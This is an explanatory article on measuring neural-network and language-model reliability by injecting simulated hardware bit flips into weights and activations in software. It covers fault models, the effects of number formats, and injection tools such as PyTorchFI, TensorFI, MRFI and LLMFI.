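# Measuring the reliability of AI models by injecting faults into their weights and activations in software

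## What fault injection measures in a running neural network

In fault injection, engineers test a computer system by deliberately corrupting part of it and recording what happens. In software-implemented fault injection, a program changes data or instructions, and nobody touches the hardware. When the system is a neural network, the program usually flips a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 in the encoding of a number inside the network. Researchers repeat this thousands or millions of times and count how often the network's output goes wrong.

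The flips imitate soft errors, which occur when a high-energy particle or a fluctuation in voltage or temperature flips a bit in a working chip but leaves the chip otherwise unharmed. Large AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs). In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that GPUs are increasingly exposed to these errors because of smaller transistors and lower operating voltages.

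### The numbers in a network and where they sit

A neural network does arithmetic on two kinds of numbers. Weights are the numbers that training has set. They stay fixed while the model is in use, and even a modest language model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate results for one particular input. The work proceeds in layers, each of which takes in a list of activations and passes a new list to the next. In a linear layer, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

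$$y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x$ is the layer's incoming activations, $W$ its weights and $y$ its outgoing activations. Computing all the outputs for many pieces of text at once is a matrix multiplication. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) report in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* that linear layers make up 94% of the computation in Llama2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, when it processes 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

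A corrupted weight $W_{ij}$ directly affects only one output of the layer, but it does so for every token until someone restores the weight. A corrupted activation $x_j$ enters the calculation of every output of the layer, but only for one token.

During inference (running a trained model), these numbers move between different parts of the GPU. The weights are stored in the GPU's main memory. The GPU copies blocks of them into caches, which are small, fast memories on the processor, and from there into registers, the tiny stores that feed the arithmetic units. The arithmetic units multiply and add, then write the results back to registers. The activations then go back to cache or main memory until the next layer needs them. Language models also keep a record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, in GPU memory. According to *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026),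 the model first reads the whole prompt, fills this cache and produces one token. It then produces each further token from the previous token and the cache, so a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token.

Most studies reduce bit flips to two cases. A memory fault corrupts a stored value, usually a weight, which stays wrong for every computation that reads it. A computation fault corrupts the result of a single calculation, and researchers simulate it by changing one activation once.

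Memory with an error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored numbers but not arithmetic. It keeps a few check bits with each word of data, computed from the word's contents. When the hardware reads the word, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. If two bits have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but cannot correct it. ECC does not catch a wrong sum from an arithmetic unit, because the memory computes its check bits from the wrong sum, so they match.

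Experimenters therefore have to decide which errors to assume ECC leaves uncorrected. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC covers registers, caches and main memory, so they flip two bits whenever they corrupt a weight. Huang and colleagues flip one, because not every GPU or on-chip store has full ECC and because a single flip is the smallest disturbance to study. A code that detects double flips would normally flag a weight with two wrong bits, so the two-bit experiment describes a machine on which that detection is absent or fails.

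### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The standard definitions come from a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

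Chai and colleagues traced one such chain through individual GPU instructions. The GPU was computing a reciprocal, and the register for the result should have held about 0.2. They flipped the top bit of the number's exponent, which sets its scale, and the value became about $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. A later instruction multiplied this value by another and added the product to a third register, which went far outside its expected range. Further calculations then used that register. The model finished its run without warning and gave a wrong output. The flipped bit was the fault, the incorrect values that followed were errors, and the wrong output was the failure.

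A fault often does not lead to a failure. It stays dormant until some computation uses the corrupted value. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a subset of its weights for each token, a damaged weight may go unused for many tokens. An error can also disappear because the program overwrites it or never needs that part of its state, or because some redundancy compensates for it. Avižienis and colleagues note that this redundancy may be unintentional, since it is hard to build a system without any.

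Where the chain ends depends on where one draws the system's boundary, because a component's failure is a fault for the system that contains it. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) corrupted single weights in language models working as agents, which call software tools and act on the results. A malformed tool call is a failure of the model but only a fault for the agent, which may notice that nothing happened and try again. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, the agent still completed its task in 24.4% of the faulted runs that contained a malformed call.

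### Masked, silent and detected outcomes

An injected run can end in three ways. If the judged output is the same as it would have been without the fault, the fault was masked. If the run finishes with a wrong output and no warning, the outcome is silent data corruption (SDC). The remaining runs are detected failures: the program crashes with an error message, or it hangs and a time limit exposes it. GPU researchers often label this last group "detected unrecoverable errors". (Older texts can mislead here. In the 2004 taxonomy a "silent failure" is a system that delivers nothing at all, which is close to the opposite of a fluent wrong answer.)

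Crashes and silent corruptions tend to have different causes. A GPU program uses many of its instructions to compute memory addresses, and a bit flip in one of those can send it to an address that does not exist. Chai and colleagues attributed more than 90% of their crashes to bad addresses, invalid registers and illegal operands. Of 200 silent corruptions they examined, 89% came from wrong numerical values. The other 11% came from wrong but legal addresses, which put correct values in the wrong place. Silent corruption is usually more troubling than a crash, because an operator can notice a crash and rerun the job.

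Studies differ in how strictly they define a wrong output. Chai and colleagues count a run as silent data corruption (SDC) if even one token differs from the fault-free text. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, Sun and colleagues check only whether the final answer matches the answer key. A run that reaches the right answer in different words therefore counts as SDC in the first study and as masked in the second. Many researchers reserve the term "critical SDC" for corruptions that change the model's decision.

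### From irradiated chips to software

Fault injection began in the 1970s, when engineers shorted connections on circuit boards. Later methods forced currents onto the pins of a chip or exposed it to electromagnetic fields and heavy-ion radiation. One radiation system, FIST, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber, with one processor under the radiation source and the other serving as the reference. The 1997 survey *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, notes that radiation mimics natural phenomena but that nobody can control exactly when and where it strikes. By then several groups had written programs that overwrote registers and memory while the target was running. These programs needed no expensive equipment and could aim at a particular application or at the operating system. With one of them, Xception,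 up to 73% of the faults injected into certain processor units produced wrong results that nothing detected. However, software cannot reach every part of a chip, and the injecting code may disturb the program under test.

The case for injecting faults in software is even stronger for neural networks. Huang and colleagues' injector, LLMFI, adds only about 10 to 15% to a model's running time. Sun and colleagues carried out more than 13 million injections in roughly 4,800 hours of GPU time, or about 1.3 seconds each. A software injector can also read the network's intermediate values. Chai and colleagues compared the activations at each layer with their fault-free values, so they could tell which component a fault had affected. A simulator of the chip's internal circuitry would trace the fault in more detail, but such simulators run orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU, and manufacturers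 do not publish the designs of their latest chips.

### The basic experiment

Most studies follow the same five steps.

1. **Golden run.** The researchers run the model without a fault and keep the output as a reference. The comparison works only if the same input always gives the same output, whereas language models normally pick their tokens partly at random. Huang and colleagues switch the randomness off and always take the highest-scoring token.
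2. **Choice of fault.** They draw a location at random. For a memory fault, Sun and colleagues pick one of the model's repeating blocks, a linear layer in that block, a row and column in the layer's table of weights, and two bits of the weight they find there.
3. **Injection.** For a memory fault they flip the bits before the run and leave them flipped until it ends. For a computation fault they use a hook, a small function that the software framework calls whenever a layer finishes, and the hook alters one number in the layer's output.
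4. **Comparison.** They set the new output against the golden run, or against the correct answer, and assign an outcome.
5. **Repetition.** They flip the same bits back and start again with another fault. A single run speaks only for a single location, and a large model has far too many locations to try them all. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 injections per input for multiple-choice and mathematics questions, and between 500 and 3,000 for other tasks.

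The choice of reference in the fourth step can determine whether a changed answer counts as an error. When outputs are scored against an answer key, a fault can raise the score. Sun and colleagues saw a considerable improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, when they injected computation faults. Compared with a golden run, each of those improved answers would count as a corruption.

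A single golden run is a less reliable reference for agents, because an agent can take a different path through the same task each time. Rubey and colleagues instead compared 8 to 13 clean runs per task with 15 to 25 runs with faults. They concede that separating the effect of a fault from ordinary variation still requires more rigorous statistics.

### A probability with a condition attached

What comes out of the five steps is an estimate of a conditional probability:

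$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{fault}) \approx \frac{\text{injected runs that failed}}{\text{all injected runs}}$$

Fault injection measures how often a run goes wrong given that a fault has occurred, because the experimenter puts a fault in every run. Chai and colleagues found that, averaged over six small language models, 21.7% of runs with one injected fault ended in a crash or a silent corruption. So if a bit flips in a register that a randomly chosen instruction is using, the run goes wrong about one time in five. Converting this figure into failures per hour also requires knowing how often bits flip in a real GPU, which has to be measured separately. Hsueh and colleagues noted in 1997 that fault injection does not supply measures such as mean time between failures or availability.

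Results also depend on the kind of fault and how the output is scored. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice reasoning and 5.01 on tasks that require longer answers. These much smaller figures are compatible with Chai and colleagues' 21.7% because the two studies inject different faults and score the output differently. Chai and colleagues' flips can land in address calculations and crash the program, while Huang and colleagues change only weights and activations. Chai and colleagues also count any different token as corruption, whereas Huang and colleagues check whether the answer is still correct. A figure means little without its fault model, which states which faults occur, where, when and how many bits they change.

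People would like to use these figures to answer two questions. One is how a model behaves when hardware faults corrupt its weights or activations. An injected bit flip directly imitates such a fault, and the doubts are about how accurate the imitation is, how many faults to inject, and which outputs to count as wrong.

Comparing a run with an injected fault to the fault-free "golden run" does not measure the mistakes a model has learned. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts conventional systems, whose developers write the decision logic into the source code, with AI systems, whose networks derive it from data. A programming mistake usually has a specific location in the code, where a tester can imitate it. A learned defect is present even when every bit is as training left it, so it is already in the golden run. If a model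 gives the same wrong answer with and without a flipped bit, the comparison counts the fault as masked and does not register the wrong answer. Any claim that injected faults reveal something about learned defects therefore needs a separate argument.

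## Which hardware faults are imitated, and what a flipped bit does to a number

A fault model specifies how long the fault lasts, whether it affects a stored number or a calculation, how many bits of the number it changes, and how many numbers it changes at once. Each choice imitates some physical events in the chip and leaves out others. The effect of a flip also depends on the number format, so the same kind of flip turns 0.5 into −0.5 in one format and into a 39-digit number in another.

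### How long the fault lasts

A transient fault, the cause of a soft error, is a brief, one-time event. A neutron from the atmosphere can flip a memory cell or cause a brief current spike in a logic circuit (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*). The spike causes an error only if it is captured by a latch, which stores one bit at the circuit's output.

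A permanent fault is physical damage, which *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes to defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. The usual model is the stuck-at fault, in which a bit stays at 0 (or at 1) regardless of the value it should have. Some damage only slows a circuit, so that the right value arrives too late, perhaps only at certain voltages. *LLM-PRISM*, which studies training, gives each such intermittent defect an activation rate $r$, the probability that the defect corrupts a training step that uses the damaged part. A hard stuck-at fault has $r = 1$, and a marginal circuit has an $r$ close to zero.

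A wrong number can last longer than the fault that caused it. If a particle flips a bit of a stored weight, the fault itself is momentary, but the weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. A stuck memory cell would still be faulty after the reload. Before the reload, both faults have the same effect on the model's answers, so holding a weight bit at the wrong value for the whole run can represent either one.

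Failure rates from stuck-at and bit-flip experiments are not directly comparable. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) inject stuck-at faults into the weights of image networks, listing both a stuck-at-0 and a stuck-at-1 fault for every bit. Trained weights do not change, so one of the two faults always sets the bit to the value it already has, so it has no effect. If an experimenter samples both equally often, the failure rate will be half that of a bit-flip experiment on the same weights, although the network is no more reliable.

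Corrupting weights also cannot imitate a stuck bit inside the processor. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues, 2022) specifies a permanent register fault by the GPU's processor cluster, the thread, the register, the bit and the value at which the bit is stuck. The injector forces the bit to that value every time the thread writes to the register. To imitate a damaged arithmetic unit, it has to corrupt every instruction that uses the unit. In tests on two small image networks, between 63% and 75% of the register faults ended in a crash or a hang. Registers hold memory addresses as well as the network's numbers, and an injector that corrupts only weights cannot reproduce faults in those addresses.

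Google's TPUs and similar accelerators use systolic arrays, grids of small processing elements that pass data to their neighbours. In the most common design, each element holds one weight in a register while activations move through the grid. *FLARE* (2026), a method for locating damaged elements, targets permanent faults in these weight registers. The array processes a large weight matrix block by block, so a single bad register can corrupt a different weight in every block, and flipping just one weight in the model understates the damage.

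### Why two bits in a weight, and one or two in an activation

Flipping a bit in a weight imitates a transient error in a memory cell, and flipping a bit in an activation imitates one in an arithmetic circuit. Error-correcting code (ECC) repairs single-bit flips in memory but not in arithmetic circuits, so Sun and colleagues flip two bits in a weight but test activations with one flip and with two. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 NVIDIA A40, A100 and H100 GPUs, all with ECC on their caches and memory. These GPUs do not log the single-bit errors they correct.

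Huang and colleagues justify studying single flips by noting that some hardware lacks full ECC. This applies especially to cheap embedded devices, where the extra circuitry may use too much power and slow the device too much, according to Ruospo and colleagues. A flip can still corrupt a weight on a well-protected GPU, because the weight passes through latches between memory and the multiplier, after the hardware has checked the stored word. A flip in a latch spoils the weight for a few multiplications and then disappears. Neither standard fault model copies this exactly, since one keeps the weight wrong for the whole run and the other changes a single result.

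The weakness of the two-bit model is that ECC normally detects a double flip. According to Cui and colleagues, an A100 or H100 then replaces the faulty memory row with a spare, and a containment mechanism terminates the processes that were using the bad address, so the user's job stops instead of returning a strange answer. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, where uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times in 54 days, or about once every 18 hours. The hardware detected an error in all 72 cases. A silent double flip in a weight is a different and presumably rarer event.

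Another assumption is that both flips land in the same weight. Ko and colleagues describe GPU memory as storing two bytes of check bits for every 32-byte block, and a block holds sixteen 16-bit weights. If two independent flips hit random bits of one block, they land in the same weight only one time in 17. Two flips in one weight therefore better match a single disturbance that upsets neighbouring cells, although Sun and colleagues choose the two positions at random within the weight.

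Real clusters of flipped bits can be much larger. In the stacked memory of an H100, one driver circuit typically serves 32 bits per access, and a defective driver can corrupt all of them. Those 32 bits can hold two whole weights, and the memory chip's internal error-correcting code can repair only 16 bits. Huang and colleagues also tested two flips in one weight, but left errors that span several memory words to future work.

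### What one flip does to 0.5

Most language models store their numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that form an integer $e$, and seven mantissa bits that form an integer $m$ between 0 and 127. For ordinary values, the number is

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right)$$

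Since 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, it has $e = 126$, or 01111110 in binary, and $m = 0$. Flipping the top exponent bit, which is worth 128, raises $e$ to 254 and the number to $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.5 instead changes $m$ from 0 to 1, which gives 0.5039.

FP16 also has 16 bits, but it uses five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa, and it subtracts 15 from the exponent instead of 127. Here 0.5 has $e = 14$. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it gives $e = 30$ and changes the number to $2^{15}$, or 32,768.

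INT8 stores an integer from −128 to 127, with no exponent, and the software multiplies this integer by a scale. With a scale of 1/128, 0.5 is stored as 64. The top bit of a signed integer counts as −128, so flipping it turns 64 into −64 and 0.5 into −0.5. At this scale, no single bit flip can change a weight by more than 1.

| Format | Bits that store 0.5 | After flipping the top exponent bit (in INT8, the top bit) | After flipping the lowest bit |
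|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0 01111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.5039 |
| FP16 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| INT8, scale 1/128 | 01000000 | −0.5 | 0.5078 |

Ko and colleagues work out the general rule for BF16. With the exponent bits numbered from 0 upwards, changing bit $p$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by $2^{2^p}$, and changing it from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. Only a 0-to-1 change in an exponent bit can make a number much larger. Division shrinks the number towards zero, so the error is never larger than the original number. A sign flip causes an error of exactly twice the number's size, and a single mantissa flip causes an error of at most half its size.

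Weights smaller than 2 in magnitude are exposed because their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 makes them far larger. Nearly all trained weights are in this range. In BF16 the top bit becomes 1 when the exponent field reaches 128, which corresponds to a magnitude of 2. A weight of 3 therefore already has a 1 there, and the flip would reduce it to practically zero. For weights between 1 and 2, the flip changes the field from 127 to 255, which the format reserves for special values, so 1.0 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result). The threshold in FP16 is also 2, but the flip multiplies a weight by only 65,536. A weight of 0.01 would become about 655 in FP16 and about $3.4 \times 10^{36}$ in BF16.

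For 0.5 in BF16, the top exponent bit is the only one of the 16 bits whose flip makes the number enormous. The next six exponent bits are already 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the number, and flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles it to 1. A random single flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, and a random pair includes it one time in 8. Two-bit faults would therefore look worse than one-bit faults even if weights and activations were equally sensitive. A fair comparison of weights and activations requires flipping two bits in both, which the two-bit activation fault of Sun and colleagues makes possible.

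INT8 keeps the effect of a bit flip mild only in the stored weights. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how the H100's tensor cores, its matrix-multiplication units, add up the products of INT8 numbers in 32-bit registers. Suppose weights and activations both have a scale of 1/128. Each unit in the register then represents 1/16,384, and flipping the register's top bit changes the sum by 131,072.

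A bit flip can also hit the scale. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a comparison of number formats under bit flips, rates plain integers as highly resilient, but gives only a medium rating to a format whose scale is also exposed to flips. Several newer formats depend heavily on shared scales. According to *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of such formats, MXFP4 stores 32 four-bit numbers with one shared eight-bit scale made up entirely of exponent bits. A flip in one of the four-bit numbers cannot push it beyond six times the scale, but a flip in the top bit of the scale multiplies or divides all 32 numbers by $2^{128}$.

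In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the circuit design of an accelerator that uses a block format similar to MXFP4. An error in the shared exponent biased every product in the block together, so the errors accumulated in the sum. In MXFP4, the shared exponents, called scales, take up about 6% of the bits, and an experiment that injects faults only into the four-bit weights will miss faults in the scales.

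Even a complete description of a bit flip may not determine the resulting value. The specification that defines MXFP4 lets hardware handle overflow in one eight-bit floating-point format either by capping the number at the largest finite value or by turning it into NaN. The same oversized number could therefore become a large activation on one chip and NaN on another.

### Faults that corrupt many values at once

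GPUs run their threads in groups of 32, called warps, and one scheduler directs each warp. A fault in the scheduler can corrupt all 32 results. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore used four fault models. The first flips one bit in the result of one instruction, and the second replaces that result with a random value. The other two replace a result in every thread of a warp, one with random values and the other with zeros. The warp-wide models come from simulations of a GPU's circuitry, in which a single fault in a shared unit affected every thread.

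The same group exposed GPUs to a neutron beam and sorted the corrupted results of matrix multiplications by the pattern of their errors. Some had one wrong element, some had several in one row or column, some had a rectangular block of four or more, and others had scattered errors. In most cases a single particle had corrupted more than one element. The blocks occur because a GPU cuts the matrices into tiles and assigns each tile to a group of threads, and if some threads fail to synchronise, the whole tile can be wrong. When the researchers injected single bit flips into the same multiplication, they got only single wrong elements.

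Permanent damage also corrupts output in patterns. Tyagi and colleagues simulated stuck bits in the H100's circuit design and collected more than 6,000 patterns of corrupted output. A stuck bit in a tensor core produced 3 × 3 patches in which every wrong number had the same bit flipped. A stuck bit in a multiply-add unit left most results correct but produced a few very large outliers. A defect in a cache line corrupted an entire matrix row. They replayed these patterns in software in their training experiments, leaving out faults that the chip would have masked, corrected or reported.

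Such patterns are more faithful to the hardware but harder to transfer. Ruospo and colleagues point out that they depend on the chip and on how the software schedules the work, so a pattern from an H100 may be of little use for a TPU. Zhang and colleagues criticize the simpler method of altering a layer's inputs or outputs in software, because it skips the movement of data inside the chip and produces errors unlike those of real faults. Flipping one bit in one activation is easy to repeat on any machine, but it excludes every fault in a scheduler, a shared cache line or a block of threads. Beam tests can show how much these missing faults matter.

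### One fault per run

Most experimenters inject only one fault per inference. Sun and colleagues argue that a second fault is extremely unlikely because an inference lasts only milliseconds or seconds. This is reasonable for particle strikes. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept even their neutron-beam experiments below one observed error per 1,000 executions, so that the results would still apply to natural radiation. But a single fault can corrupt more than one number, as the warp-wide errors show.

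The argument is weaker for stored weights. A server may hold the same weights in memory for weeks, and if no ECC protects them, flips accumulate from one inference to the next. Some researchers therefore set a bit error rate, the probability that any given bit is wrong, and flip many bits at once. Ko and colleagues use rates of $10^{-10}$ and above. Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion 16-bit weights, or $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ bits, so the lowest of these rates produces about 13 flips in the weights alone. These experiments measure how many scattered errors a model can tolerate, not how it reacts to a single one. Scattered flips are also very different from the burst of errors caused by a failed memory driver.

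Ruospo and colleagues object to injecting several faults at once because there are practically infinitely many ways to combine them and no statistical rule for choosing among the combinations. The results can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, with no connection to the true failure rate. Tyagi and colleagues avoid this problem for damaged hardware by simulating a single recurring defect. They assign it to one GPU for the rest of a training run and, each time it becomes active, corrupt whatever part of the model that GPU might be computing.

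## How the tools insert a fault during inference

An injector can insert a fault into a neural network's layers, the instructions that run them, or the chip circuits that carry out those instructions. Developers write the layers in a software library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and compilers and vendors' libraries turn them into instructions. Injecting faults into the layers is fast and makes it possible to tell exactly which weight or activation changed. Lower-level injection can reproduce faults that have no equivalent in the layers, such as a wrong memory address, but each run takes longer and the results apply to fewer machines.

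### Hooks in PyTorch

PyTorchFI, a 2020 fault injector for image networks, set the pattern for many later tools. It uses hooks, which PyTorch already provides, so neither the network nor PyTorch itself needs editing. In *PyTorchFI*, Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues explain why they rejected two other designs. Adding an extra layer after every convolution (the operation in which an image network slides a small grid of weights over the picture) would have required users to rewrite each network they wanted to test. Editing PyTorch's source code would have required separate versions for CPUs and GPUs, and repairs after each new release.

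The user gives PyTorchFI the model, the size of its input images and the number format. PyTorchFI runs one dummy image through the network to record the number of layers and the size of their outputs, so that it can reject a location that does not exist. The user then picks a location and a change: flip a bit, set the number to zero, replace it with a random value, or apply a custom function. During the run, the hook on each layer goes through the list of chosen locations and alters those in its layer. Weights are already in memory before the run starts, so PyTorchFI overwrites them in advance without a hook, and the network then runs at its normal speed.

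Hooks can read and change any layer's output, but they cannot access the processor's registers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest imitating a register fault by flipping bits in one or several activations. This works only if the experimenter knows which activations the register fault would corrupt, and PyTorch doesn't provide that information.

### Copying or splitting the network in TensorFlow

Inserting a fault is harder in TensorFlow 1. A program there builds a graph of operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications, and cannot change the graph afterwards. The operations run as compiled C++ code, which a Python tool cannot intercept. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) therefore copies the whole graph. The copy has a Python version of every operation, which computes the same result as the original but can also corrupt it.

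Suppose the graph adds 2 and 3 and multiplies the sum by an input of 4. The original graph returns 20. In the copy, the addition gives 5, or 101 in binary. If the tool flips the middle bit, the 5 becomes a 7 and the multiplication returns 28. Both graphs take the same inputs, the copy passes no data back to the original, and the program selects which graph to execute on each run.

TensorFI 1 corrupts only the outputs of operations and treats the stored weights as fault-free. Its settings determine how many faults a run receives, which can affect the results more than the choice of network does. One mode corrupts a single operation in the whole graph, and another corrupts one instance of every type of operation. For a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and carries an internal state, the rate of silent data corruption (SDC) was below 1% in the first mode and around 38% in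 the second.

TensorFlow 2 normally executes each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so by default there is no graph to copy. *Fault Injection for TensorFlow Applications*, by Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, presents both the older tool and TensorFI 2, which works on layers instead. To inject a weight fault, TensorFI 2 fetches a layer's weights, changes some of them and stores them back before the run. To inject an activation fault, it splits the network at the chosen layer. It runs the first part, which ends with that layer, then corrupts the layer's output and feeds it to the second part.

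Developers can define a TensorFlow 2 model in three ways, and TensorFI 2 should produce the same results for all of them. Narayanan and colleagues checked this by flipping ten weight bits at a time in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The SDC rates were 8.8%, 8.2% and 9.1%, and the differences were within the margin of error. However, the researchers left the image network ResNet out of one activation experiment because bugs kept TensorFI 2 from injecting faults into some of its layers.

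### Putting the experiment in a settings file

After thousands of runs, an experimenter needs to know which bit flipped in which run, and may want to repeat the same faults on a modified network. PyTorchALFI, an extension of PyTorchFI from Intel Labs, addresses this. As Gräfe, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, explain, the user describes the experiment in a text file, and the tool draws all the faults before the first run. It stores them as a table with one column per fault. The rows of the table give the position in the batch of images, the layer, the channel, the coordinates and the bit to flip. The number of columns is

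$$n = \text{images} \times \text{passes through the images} \times \text{faults per image}$$

so 1,000 images, one pass and two faults per image need 2,000 columns.

The experimenter can load the same table again for a network with added protection, to test both versions with identical faults. PyTorchALFI can also run the original, faulty and protected networks in step on the same images. It saves the value of each altered number before and after the fault, along with any resulting infinities and NaNs. For weight faults, another setting determines whether the fault lasts for one image, one batch or a whole pass through the data. The experimenter can use this to simulate how long a damaged model runs before someone reloads it.

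MRFI separates the settings from the model's code in a similar way. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MRFI*, arrange the settings as a tree that mirrors the nesting of the network's layers, so each layer can have its own. (This is a different Huang from the first author of the language-model injector LLMFI.) Four components do the work:

- The quantizer converts floating-point numbers to integers before the fault and back again afterwards. A network running in floating point can thus imitate a chip that computes with integers.
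- The selector picks the positions. It uses a fixed position for permanent damage and random ones for soft errors.
- The error model changes the numbers at those positions, for example by flipping a bit, forcing a value to zero or adding noise.
- The observer compares activations with the golden run, and can report how many changed and by how much.

A tool can inject faults at a given bit error rate by drawing a random number for every bit, but this is slow. Multiplying the number of positions by the error rate and injecting that many faults is faster, but the product may not be a whole number. With a million positions and a rate of $10^{-7}$, the product is 0.1, and rounding it down would leave every run without a fault. MRFI instead draws the number of faults from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the product, so in this example about one run in ten gets at least one fault.

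### What the injection costs

The time a tool adds depends mostly on whether the network's arithmetic still runs in the framework's optimised code. The developers of four tools reported these times:

| Tool | Test | Without a fault | With one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorchFI | One image, 19 networks | Typically under 0.2 s | Within 10 ms of the fault-free time |
| MRFI | One accuracy test on a GPU | 86.83 s | 87.94 s |
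| TensorFI 1 | 50 predictions by ResNet-18 | 3.76 s | 300 s |
| TensorFI 2 | 50 predictions by ResNet-50 | 1.24 s | 46.04 s |

TensorFI 1 is slow because it replaces compiled operations with Python ones. Its overhead averaged about 78 times the normal running time across nine networks, compared with 35 times for TensorFI 2. Narayanan and colleagues still needed only three to four hours for a typical set of 10,000 injections, because their networks were small. Such a slowdown would be much harder to accept for a language model with billions of weights.

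The times above are for a single fault. Colucci, Steininger and Shafique (2022) built *enpheeph* to inject many faults at once, as might happen when a fault hits a chip's control logic. The tool builds a mask of the same shape as a layer's weights or outputs, marking every bit to change, and a hook applies the whole mask at once. With 100,000 faults, enpheeph added less than 20% to the running time. The paper reports an overhead of 200% for PyTorchFI and 100,000,000% for TensorFI 2, which would make a one-second run take more than eleven days.

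The ranking is plausible, but the timings are not directly comparable. Colucci and colleagues timed the two older tools on AlexNet, a small image network, whereas enpheeph's figure is an average over their experiments with other networks on both CPUs and GPUs. Their table of features also calls for some caution because it lists PyTorchFI as running only on CPUs, although Mahmoud and colleagues had timed it on a GPU two years earlier.

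### Language models: choosing the moment as well as the place

Language models have far more weights than these image networks, so flipping bits can become slow. PyTorch offers bitwise operations on integers but not on floating-point numbers, so older injectors often pass each number to a slower Python library. LLMEI, the injector in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by having PyTorch read the same bits as an integer. For example, 0.5 in 32-bit floating point has the same bits as the integer 1,056,964,608. Flipping the top exponent bit adds $2^{30}$ to this integer, and reading the result as a floating-point number gives about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

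LLMEI flips bits across a whole table of weights at once, using a map of the bits to flip. The user's settings file gives either an error rate or a fixed number of flips for each part of the model. Wen and colleagues report that flipping a whole table at once made the injection step more than 1,000 times faster. The speedup does not apply to the time the model takes to produce its answer.

A language model also runs once for each new token in its answer, so an experimenter may want to choose when a fault occurs. LLMFI, an injector that Huang and colleagues built on PyTorch and a widely used library of language models, lets the user make this choice. The user writes a settings file, and three components carry out its instructions.

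The Injector uses hooks to make the change. For a computation fault, a hook runs just after a layer finishes and alters one of the resulting activations. For a memory fault, a hook runs just before a layer starts and alters a weight the layer will read. The user can specify which bit to change or have it chosen at random.

The Inspector finds where to insert the fault. The user can choose a single linear layer, a larger unit such as the attention layer (which lets the model draw on earlier tokens), or one of the model's repeating blocks. Companies name and divide these parts differently, so the Inspector searches the model's list of parts for names that match a pattern.

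The Scheduler picks the moment. LLMFI splits a language model's usual first pass in two, one to fill the key-value cache and one to produce the first token, so that it can inject a fault into either. In outline, a run goes like this:

```
switch the injector on
cache = model(all prompt tokens)            # prefill: keep only the cache
token = best(model(last prompt token, cache))    # first token
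repeat for each further token:
    token = best(model(token, cache))            # decode
switch the injector off
```

The model adds to the cache at every call, and `best` takes the highest-scoring token. A fault in the prefill pass can affect the answer only through the cache, because LLMFI throws away that pass's other output. A fault in the first-token pass can change the first word directly, while a fault in a later decode step cannot change the words already generated.

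Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, makes runs repeatable but less realistic, since many deployed models sample at random. The extra pass may also change the fault-free answer. In the published pseudocode, the first pass already includes the last prompt token, and the second pass feeds it in again. If the software follows the pseudocode exactly, the model processes that token twice, and the golden run needs the same two passes for a fair comparison.

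On Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, a multiple-choice question took 780 to 840 milliseconds without LLMFI and 870 to 920 with it. The overhead of roughly 10 to 15% comes partly from the additional pass and partly from the hooks, which check at every step whether it is time to insert the fault. Faults late in a long answer therefore add the most time.

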